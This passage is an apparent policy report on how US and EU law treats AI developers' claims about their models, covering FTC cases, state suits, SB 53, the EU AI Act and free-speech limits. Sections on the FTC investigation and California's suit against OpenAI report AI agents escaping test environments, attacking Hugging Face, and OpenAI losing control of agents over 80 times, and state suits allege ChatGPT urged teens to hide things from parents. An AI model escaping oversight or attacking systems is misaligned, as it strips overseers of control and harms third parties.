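Many companies settle by signing a consent order, in which they accept restrictions without admitting liability. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. To recover customers' money after an administrative case, it must convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. But a company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, and the maximum is currently more than $50,000. A first order is therefore a little like an FDA warning letter, except that it is binding and usually lasts 20 years.

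### Four cases about accuracy

In September 2024 the FTC announced a crackdown on deceptive AI claims. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, cites the crackdown as an example of the agency's normal work against deception. Three FTC cases from that period, and one brought by the Texas attorney general, concerned how well a product performed.

| Company and product | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Remedy |
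|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98 percent accurate | Independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general writing | Have reliable evidence for future claims, notify customers, report to the FTC |
| IntelliVision, face recognition software | Among the most accurate on the market, with no gender or racial bias | It was not in the top 100 in US government tests, and error rates varied by sex and region of birth | No claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing |
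| Evolv, AI weapons scanners | Detects weapons and ignores harmless items | Scanners missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing, and flagged harmless items | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Pieces Technologies, AI summaries of hospital records | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was likely inaccurate | Explain each advertised metric or hire an independent auditor, and disclose known harmful uses |

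None of the four companies paid a penalty. All of them settled, so no court tested the evidence. The 53 percent figure for Workado is therefore an allegation that the company chose not to contest, and Pieces denied having misstated its hallucination rate.

Workado's mistake is easy to repeat in AI documentation. According to the FTC, the company said its detector was trained on a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model was suited only to academic text. Workado might have been able to defend its 98 percent figure if it had limited the claim to academic text. A developer makes the same error when it tests a model on competition mathematics and advertises the score as a measure of reasoning.

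The Pieces case is the closest to current system cards because it concerned a language model's false statements. Pieces claimed a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. To be confident of that, reviewers would have had to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination, based on the approximation that when no errors are found, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of attempts. The claim also depended on what Pieces counted as "severe". Texas required Pieces to define its metrics and explain how it calculated them, but did not set a maximum error rate. Requiring the same disclosure from any developer that advertises a hallucination rate would be sensible.

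The FTC also brought a case against DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot it called a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), an article by lawyers at Covington, lists the case among the FTC's earlier actions on claims about AI capabilities. A developer that calls its model "PhD-level" without comparing it with people who have PhDs is making a similarly untested claim.

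### Why the FTC canceled the Rytr order

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature produced reviews with specific details the user had not supplied, and that people could post these reviews to deceive shoppers. In December 2024 the agency banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, dissented.

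A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC canceled the order. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law, that a tool's potential for misuse was not enough to justify banning it, and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

The reversal shows how much a settlement can depend on who runs the agency, but it doesn't weaken the accuracy cases much. The FTC had based its case against Rytr on what customers might do with the tool, not on what Rytr said about it. Workado settled in 2025, under the same chairman who later canceled the Rytr order, so the FTC evidently still considered unsupported accuracy claims worth pursuing.

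### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers. Both of its commissioners voted to seek comments. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, as part of a campaign against state AI laws.

The FTC reasons that AI companies have promised accurate and objective answers, within the limits of the technology. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the agency quotes the companies' marketing as evidence of that promise. Under this theory, a company that steers answers toward an undisclosed ideological goal would be deceiving its customers. As Inside Privacy explains, the theory would also cover a company that altered answers to comply with a state law, and the FTC suggests that federal law may override such state laws.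 Ordinary hallucinations would generally not count as deception. A company could protect itself by disclosing the steering, but a disclosure in fine print would not be enough.

The proposal drew criticism from groups that rarely agree with one another:

- Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three civil liberties and consumer groups, argue that the FTC would become a judge of truth. They compare the plan to ordering newspapers with an undisclosed agenda to change their editing or print a disclaimer. They also object that accuracy has no clear meaning for a language model as a whole, since many questions have no single correct answer.
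- The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects to the assumption that correcting bias makes a model less accurate.
- R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state laws, but opposes what the free-market think tank calls "algorithmic speech-policing".
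- ICLE, a law and economics research center, writes that the FTC has not identified any state law that a company could obey only by deceiving its customers.
- Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the plan with the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers.

These objections are mostly to regulating what models say to users. Several of the critics accept that the FTC can regulate what developers say about their models. The three civil liberties groups write that the agency keeps ample authority over AI companies' marketing claims, and ICLE supports careful cases against false factual claims in advertising. These groups would therefore object much less on principle to a rule about claims in documentation than to the July proposal.

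ICLE also objects that AI companies' own warnings make it hard to show that anyone expected a chatbot to be always right. OpenAI tells users that "accuracy will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google and others print similar warnings. ICLE also thinks a court might treat xAI's "truth-seeking" description of its Grok model as puffery. Both points are reasonable for vague promises but weaker for specific ones. A buyer who reads "98 percent accurate" beside a warning that mistakes are possible will expect about two mistakes in a hundred, not 47.

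The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

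On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that each is more than 50 pages long. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Curi that the FTC wants marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and that it plans to compel senior executives to answer questions. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), so the detail about marketing rests on one anonymous source.

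If that source is right, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers about safety with the companies' own records. METR made a similar comparison for one sentence in Anthropic's August risk report, but only with Anthropic's permission, which the FTC doesn't need. However, the FTC can investigate a company without accusing it of wrongdoing, and it can close an investigation without bringing a case or publishing what it learned.

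### The states' suits against OpenAI

Also on October 14, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them.

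Florida had sued first, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that its product was safe and played down the product's tendency to make dangerous errors. On September 28 the state asked the court for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General is separately investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's deceptive trade practices law in connection with a hacking incident during testing.

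Much of this litigation concerns ChatGPT's behavior, which would be harmful regardless of what OpenAI said about it. The allegations about OpenAI's assurances of safety are more relevant to documentation. To prove them, a state has to identify what OpenAI told people and show that it was misleading, so a court may have to decide what "safe" means when a developer says it about a chatbot. None of the allegations has been proven yet.

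The suits could also cost a developer much more than a first FTC order. Many state laws allow penalties for a first violation, and states can negotiate together. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on its social media platforms.

### What investors can do

Companies also describe their AI to investors. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a company uses or how well it works, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has treated it as ordinary securities fraud or misstatement. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI they did not have. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its drive-through voice system eliminated the need for people to take orders. According to the SEC,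 people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million, of telling investors that software completed more than 90 percent of purchases automatically. They alleged that the true rate was effectively zero and that contractors abroad were making the purchases by hand.

Private investors also sue, and by one count they filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025. In one, Apple shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI features to its voice assistant, Siri. The number of suits is a poor measure of dishonesty, because lawyers tend to file after a share price falls, whatever the cause.

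A developer takes on more liability when it first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing the business and its risks. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving intent, whereas the Cruise investors had to show intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research would therefore be riskier in a prospectus if the company again left out its central estimate.

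The prospectus has a format similar to a drug label's. The SEC requires a section on risk factors, and if that section runs to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Lawyers and journalists can check the prospectus against the developer's system cards for contradictions. If the developer reports in a system card that a model became worse at resisting attackers, but promises ever safer models in the prospectus, investors have initial evidence for a lawsuit.

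All of this protects investors, though, and their interests differ from users'. A chatbot that often gets medicine doses wrong may harm many people without affecting the share price. A prospectus also covers the whole company, so it may not mention a particular model's failures. Companies protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk in long, undifferentiated warnings that people don't read.

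### The advertising industry's own review

The quickest corrections have come from NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, which can open a case without a complaint. Four large technology companies have changed or dropped AI claims after NAD questioned them.

Apple put the words "Available Now" above a list of AI features on its website, although some had not been released. NAD found that a footnote about later release dates was not prominent enough, and Apple agreed to follow its recommendations. Google stopped showing a video of its Gemini model after NAD asked whether it accurately depicted the model's performance. Samsung dropped a claim that a refrigerator automatically recognizes the food inside it.

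The Microsoft case is the most useful for judging AI documentation. Microsoft advertised that 67 to 75 percent of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. NAD concluded that the survey showed only that people felt more productive, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain what it was based on. People can misjudge their own productivity, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

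The National Advertising Division (NAD) can't punish companies or demand their internal test results. If a company refuses to take part or comply, NAD may refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and most companies comply. NAD's decisions concern advertising, so they can cover a launch post but might not cover a long technical report.

### What deception law lacks

Drug companies must have their evidence reviewed before they sell a product, but under deception law a regulator usually gets involved only after customers have relied on a claim. Evolv's scanner missed the knife in October 2022, and the FTC announced its settlement in November 2024. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have released several newer ones by then. An order can still cover what the developer says about later models, but it would often do nothing for people who chose the old one.

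Deception law also sets no format for AI documentation. It requires developers to have evidence for the claims they make, so they can comply by making fewer claims. They don't have to list a model's limitations, put the most serious one first, or report the same measurements as their rivals, unless leaving something out would mislead. The Texas agreement comes closest to a labeling rule, but it applies to only one company. Some state statutes now require particular disclosures from AI developers.

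No regulator or court appears to have ruled yet on a benchmark table published by a leading AI developer. Such a case would be harder than the one against Workado, whose product had one function and one accuracy figure. Every score in a benchmark table may be correct, so the FTC would have to challenge an implied claim, such as that the scores in a row are comparable. The agency can sometimes infer an implied claim from the document alone. Otherwise, it needs evidence of how reasonable readers understood the document, such as a survey. The developer would answer that its readers are engineers who know to check the footnotes. Either side could win a case over Anthropic's row of cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.2, which would make a good test of these questions.

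## What AI-specific laws require documentation to say

Deception law lets an AI developer decide what its documentation covers, as long as the result doesn't mislead. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union go further and require developers of the most powerful models to document specific items. Most of these items concern catastrophes or are technical facts for regulators, so they give little help to a customer choosing a model. The closest equivalent to a drug label is in medicine, where some AI documentation already counts as labeling.

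### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. An equally capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition. Beginning by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

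The developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases such a model. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, gives the required contents:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the types of output it produces
- the intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on use

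Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took to follow their own safety frameworks. A developer can comply under the act by including all of this in a system card or model card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

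The act does not require benchmark scores, rates of false statements or known failures in ordinary use. A developer could write "general-purpose assistant" under intended uses without showing that the model does any task well. A drug label, by contrast, may list only uses supported by substantial evidence.

SB 53 doesn't set a standard of evidence for the risk assessments either. Each large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework, which must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of outside assessors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a design in which companies are trusted to choose suitable practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is less developed, since the report says California needs to strengthen its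 capacity for evaluating models, and the act gives no agency a right to repeat a developer's tests.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers such statements wherever they appear, including in system cards, launch posts and executives' interviews.

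Catastrophic risk here means only the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

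The ban therefore doesn't cover an inflated coding score, a false hallucination rate, or a false claim that a chatbot responds well to people who talk about suicide, even though someone could die after relying on that last claim. A developer that hid its model's ability to attack computer systems might break SB 53, but if it exaggerated the same model's ability to repair them, it would be subject only to the deception laws that apply to every product.

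The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity does not excuse a claim with no reasonable grounds. The FTC Act is stricter, because even an honest and careful mistake can count as deceptive under it. Anthropic's August statement about how much AI had sped up its research would be a hard case, if it concerned catastrophic risk at all. The statement matched the company's central estimate, which is evidence of good faith, but California could argue that leaving out that estimate was unreasonable.

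The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Amendments to the bill included the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but owes no fine under it. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act has no equivalent of the forfeitures and civil claims that made up most of Purdue's payment.

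### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework that OpenAI published in May, as the act requires, committed the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and giving each a tier from one to three. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

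OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal document that the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said a newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

The Midas Project seems to have the better argument, because SB 53 requires a summary of the results even if OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. But the group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had promised something specific. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise merely to "consider" loss of control, so SB 53 encourages vague frameworks just as advertising law encourages vague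 slogans. A regulator could reduce this incentive by specifying some of the tests itself.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws may suit the case better because they let a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 offers only fines for misleading statements.

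Part of the complaint is about documentation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

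Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. An ordinary reader, without subpoena power, would have even more trouble checking such assurances. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years but does not specify who may inspect them. As of early December 2026, no case under SB 53 itself appears to have reached a court.

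### New York, Illinois and independent audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators revised it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the New York, California and Illinois laws. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

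The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has the same penalties as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It bans misleading statements about the same two subjects as California's, catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This ban doesn't cover an inflated coding score either. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and transparency reports are due from 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm wrote before the signing.

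Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and the law sets rules for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report. An auditor checking compliance with a safety framework could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's missing tiers by asking to see them, but would have no reason to rerun a coding benchmark.

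California passed two AI audit laws in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must open by January 1, 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may perform a "covered AI audit". A covered AI audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

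These two laws therefore regulate auditors more than developers. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Auditors' independence matters because a developer that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too critical. But neither law requires anyone to check the performance claims in a launch post.

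### What the EU requires, and who gets to read it

The European Union's AI Act requires more information than the American laws do but makes less of it public. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, a much larger group than California's frontier developers, and requires different documentation for different readers.

| Reader | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|
| The Commission's AI Office and national regulators, on request | Annex XI: intended tasks, design, training process, data, computing power, energy use and test results |
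| Companies building the model into their own products | Annex XII: intended tasks, technical requirements, input and output limits, and information about the data |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

The second group must also receive enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII does not list test scores, though, so a provider has some freedom in how it meets this duty. Someone who only subscribes to a chatbot has no right to either of the first two sets of documents. Providers of open-source models do not have to supply either set unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

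For models with systemic risk, Annex XI comes closer than any American AI law to a rule on evidence. The provider must describe its evaluation criteria, metrics and method of identifying limitations, and report the results. A separate article requires it to use standardized test protocols that reflect the state of the art. A regulator could use this file to discover that a score came from the best of several attempts, which a customer could not learn from the launch post.

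In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that turns these lists into a form. Each entry is marked for the AI Office, national regulators or companies that build on the model. Signatories promise to keep the form up to date, control its quality and keep each version for ten years, but they need only consider making the information public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show compliance in some other way.

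The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but the proposal kept the documentation duties in Article 53.

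The accuracy rule protects regulators, since it covers what a provider tells the Commission. If a developer told the AI Office the truth but exaggerated in its launch post, the Commission could not fine the developer under this rule. The EU's general law against misleading advertising to consumers would apply instead, much as the FTC Act does in the United States. The AI Office could still compare the post with the developer's file. The file could then serve part of the purpose of an approved drug label, if regulators pass what they find to the authorities that police advertising.

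### AI in medicine

Software that detects tumors on a scan is a medical device, and US law treats the maker's instructions and brochures as labeling. A ban on misbranding very similar to the one for drugs therefore covers a model card for such a product. The FDA also sees the proposed labeling before the device goes on sale. However, it clears most AI devices because they are similar enough to an existing device, and showing that similarity takes much less evidence than a new drug needs.

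In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, with a sample model card in an appendix. The draft recommends that labeling state:

- that the device uses AI, and how
- what data goes in, what comes out, and how much of the work is automated
- what data the maker used to develop and test the model
- how well the model performed, including for different groups of patients
- its known limitations

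These recommendations cover most of what SB 53 leaves out, and they are practical because the device has a stated use. The agency planned to finalize the guidance in its 2026 fiscal year, but even final guidance does not bind companies. A maker can depart from the sample card but must still follow the ban on misleading labeling. None of this applies to general-purpose chatbots as long as the FDA keeps to its commissioner's position on software that only provides information.

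A second federal rule covers electronic health record software, which hospitals use to predict, for example, which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Since January 2025, a company that wants federal certification for its records software has had to give users up to 31 facts about each predictive tool it supplies. These include the tool's purpose, unsuitable uses, the data behind it, steps to make it fair, any outside validation, performance measures, and the update schedule. The descriptions must be complete, current and in plain language.

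The rule requires disclosure but not good results, so a company could report that nobody outside it had ever validated a tool and still remain certified. That disclosure could still be useful, because a hospital that sees the gap can test the tool on its own patients before relying on it. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these AI disclosures, which it called "model card" requirements, as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden of certification. The rule was then the most detailed in the US on AI documentation, and it had applied in practice for less than a year.

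Sara Gerke, a law professor, argued in the *George Washington Law Review* in 2023 that AI medical devices urgently needed labeling standards, because the FDA was deciding case by case what their labels had to include. She proposed a label with eleven types of information, including indications for use, details of the data sets, limitations, warnings, and privacy and security, presented like the nutrition facts on food packages. Devices that keep learning after sale would have a "dynamic" label that changes as the device does. In later work she added a simpler label modeled on the symbols some countries put on the front of food packages.

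Gerke designed the label for devices, but thought it had lessons for other AI products. The dynamic label is the part most worth copying, provided developers run new tests before changing it. For a general-purpose model, the first of her eleven types of information, indications for use, would have to become the uses the developer advertises. Gerke's proposal is a legal argument, and nobody has shown that doctors choose better tools with such a label. The drug facts box suggests they might if the label included comparable numbers.

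In the table below, US law covers all three parts of the question only for health devices. The table leaves out federal bills that Congress has not passed and laws on narrower subjects, such as California's training-data disclosure requirement, which xAI is challenging in court.

| Law | Required content | Evidence behind it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add catastrophic-risk summaries | Assessments under the developer's own framework | Bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the framework; up to $1 million per violation |
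| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | Similar to California, with reports from 2028 | The developer's own framework, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Same subjects as California; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Detailed technical file, mostly not public | Test results; standardized protocols for models with systemic risk | Fines for misleading regulators, up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million |
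| FDA device law | Directions for use; draft guidance adds performance and limitations | FDA review before sale, usually by comparison with an existing device | False or misleading labeling is misbranding |
| Health-records rule (repeal proposed) | Up to 31 facts about each predictive tool | Must disclose any validation, but need not have done it | Descriptions must be complete and current to keep certification |

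## Limits that free-speech law sets on such rules

Drug-style rules for AI documentation would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. When Kordel lost in the Supreme Court in 1948, commercial advertising had almost no constitutional protection. It now has much more, largely because of cases about medicines. The government may still punish false or misleading advertising, and it can usually require a company to disclose plain facts about its product. It has much more trouble defending a rule that bans true claims or makes a company publish an opinion.

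### How courts test rules on commercial speech

In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law that barred pharmacists from advertising their prices. In the early 1970s, the price of 40 tablets of one antibiotic had ranged from $2.59 to $6.00 in Richmond. Virginia feared that price competition would drive careful pharmacists out of business. The Court held that the state could set standards for pharmacists but could not protect people by keeping them ignorant of lawful prices. It added that a state might require warnings to keep an advertisement from deceiving people. Zywicki cites the case in arguing against the FDA's plan to abolish adequate provision.

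Four years later, in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission*, the Court set out a test for restrictions on commercial speech:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

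New York had banned electric utilities from advertising that promoted electricity use. The ban failed the fourth step because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances that might have saved energy. Lawyers call the four-step test intermediate scrutiny. For most other speech, a law that dictates what someone must say faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026).

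Courts can apply a more lenient test to rules that require disclosure. An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe litigation costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding facts. A state may therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

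The Court narrowed this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a challenge by centers that counsel pregnant women against abortion. California required licensed clinics to post a notice about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and abortion is controversial. Unlicensed centers had to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. Although this was a fact about the centers themselves, the Court found the rule too burdensome, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 more words in as many as 13 languages. The majority wrote that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

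Lower courts now disagree about when the easier test applies. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have used it to uphold cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat, neither of which corrects a particular deceptive advertisement. Some judges would limit it to laws against deception. Others apply *Central Hudson* without deciding whether the easier test applies.

Much therefore depends on who has to prove that a claim misleads. The government must justify a restriction on truthful commercial speech. Under substantiation law, though, a regulator only has to show that the seller's evidence is missing or inadequate, not that the claim is false. Proving a claim about an AI model false might require the regulator to repeat a test it has no access to.

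### Truthful promotion of drugs

In 1997 Congress let pharmacists mix drugs for individual patients without FDA approval, provided they did not advertise particular mixtures. The advertising ban was meant to stop pharmacies from manufacturing drugs on a large scale without a license. The Supreme Court struck it down by 5 to 4 in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), because Congress could have limited how much pharmacies sold instead of restricting their advertising. The Court also suggested that a label stating that the FDA had not tested the drug would be a less restrictive way to address patients' ignorance of the risks. The government had not argued that the advertisements were misleading, so the case did not settle what it could do about misleading ones.

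*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned records of what individual doctors prescribed, which drug companies bought to tailor their sales pitches. Unless the doctor consented, Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing and drug companies from using them for that purpose, but it let researchers use them. The Court struck down the law by 6 to 3 because it singled out one kind of speech and one kind of speaker. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that ordinary regulation does this constantly. A rule on AI developers' launch posts would also single out one kind of speech and speaker. The majority wrote that Vermont would lose even under the usual test for commercial speech, so it left open whether such laws must pass a stricter one.

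Lower courts then applied these rulings to off-label promotion. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a strong sedative that the FDA had approved for symptoms of narcolepsy. A doctor working with investigators recorded him recommending it for other conditions, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York voted 2 to 1 to throw out the conviction. The majority held that the government could not prosecute someone merely for truthful speech promoting a lawful use of an approved drug. The ruling did not protect false or misleading promotion or rule out using a company's words as evidence of intended use. Judge Debra Ann Livingston warned in dissent that the decision undermined drug approval, since a company could get approval for one narrow use and then promote the drug for others.

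In *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), a drug company sued over claims it had not yet made. The FDA had approved Amarin's fish-oil drug Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat. A trial showed that the drug also lowered triglycerides in people whose levels were high but not very high. The FDA refused to approve that use because studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled that Amarin could probably tell doctors about the trial if it also told them about the doubt. He reviewed each proposed statement, revised some, and left Amarin responsible for keeping them accurate as new studies appeared. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties settled in 2016.

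Amarin made a truthful claim about a surrogate endpoint, and a benchmark score is usually the same kind of claim. In 2018 a large trial found that Vascepa reduced heart attacks and similar events, although some researchers think the choice of placebo exaggerated the benefit. Encainide and flecainide also improved a surrogate endpoint, but they increased deaths. A true claim about a surrogate can therefore lead doctors to prescribe either a helpful drug or a deadly one.

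### A ban on unsubstantiated performance claims

A developer that advertises a coding score it cannot support is misleading buyers about its evidence, and under the first step of *Central Hudson*, misleading commercial speech gets no First Amendment protection. A rule requiring developers to have evidence for their claims is therefore the easiest of the possible AI rules to defend. The main danger is requiring too much evidence. A law that required a randomized trial for every performance claim, whatever the claim said, could fail as the FTC's blanket demand for two trials did in the POM Wonderful case.

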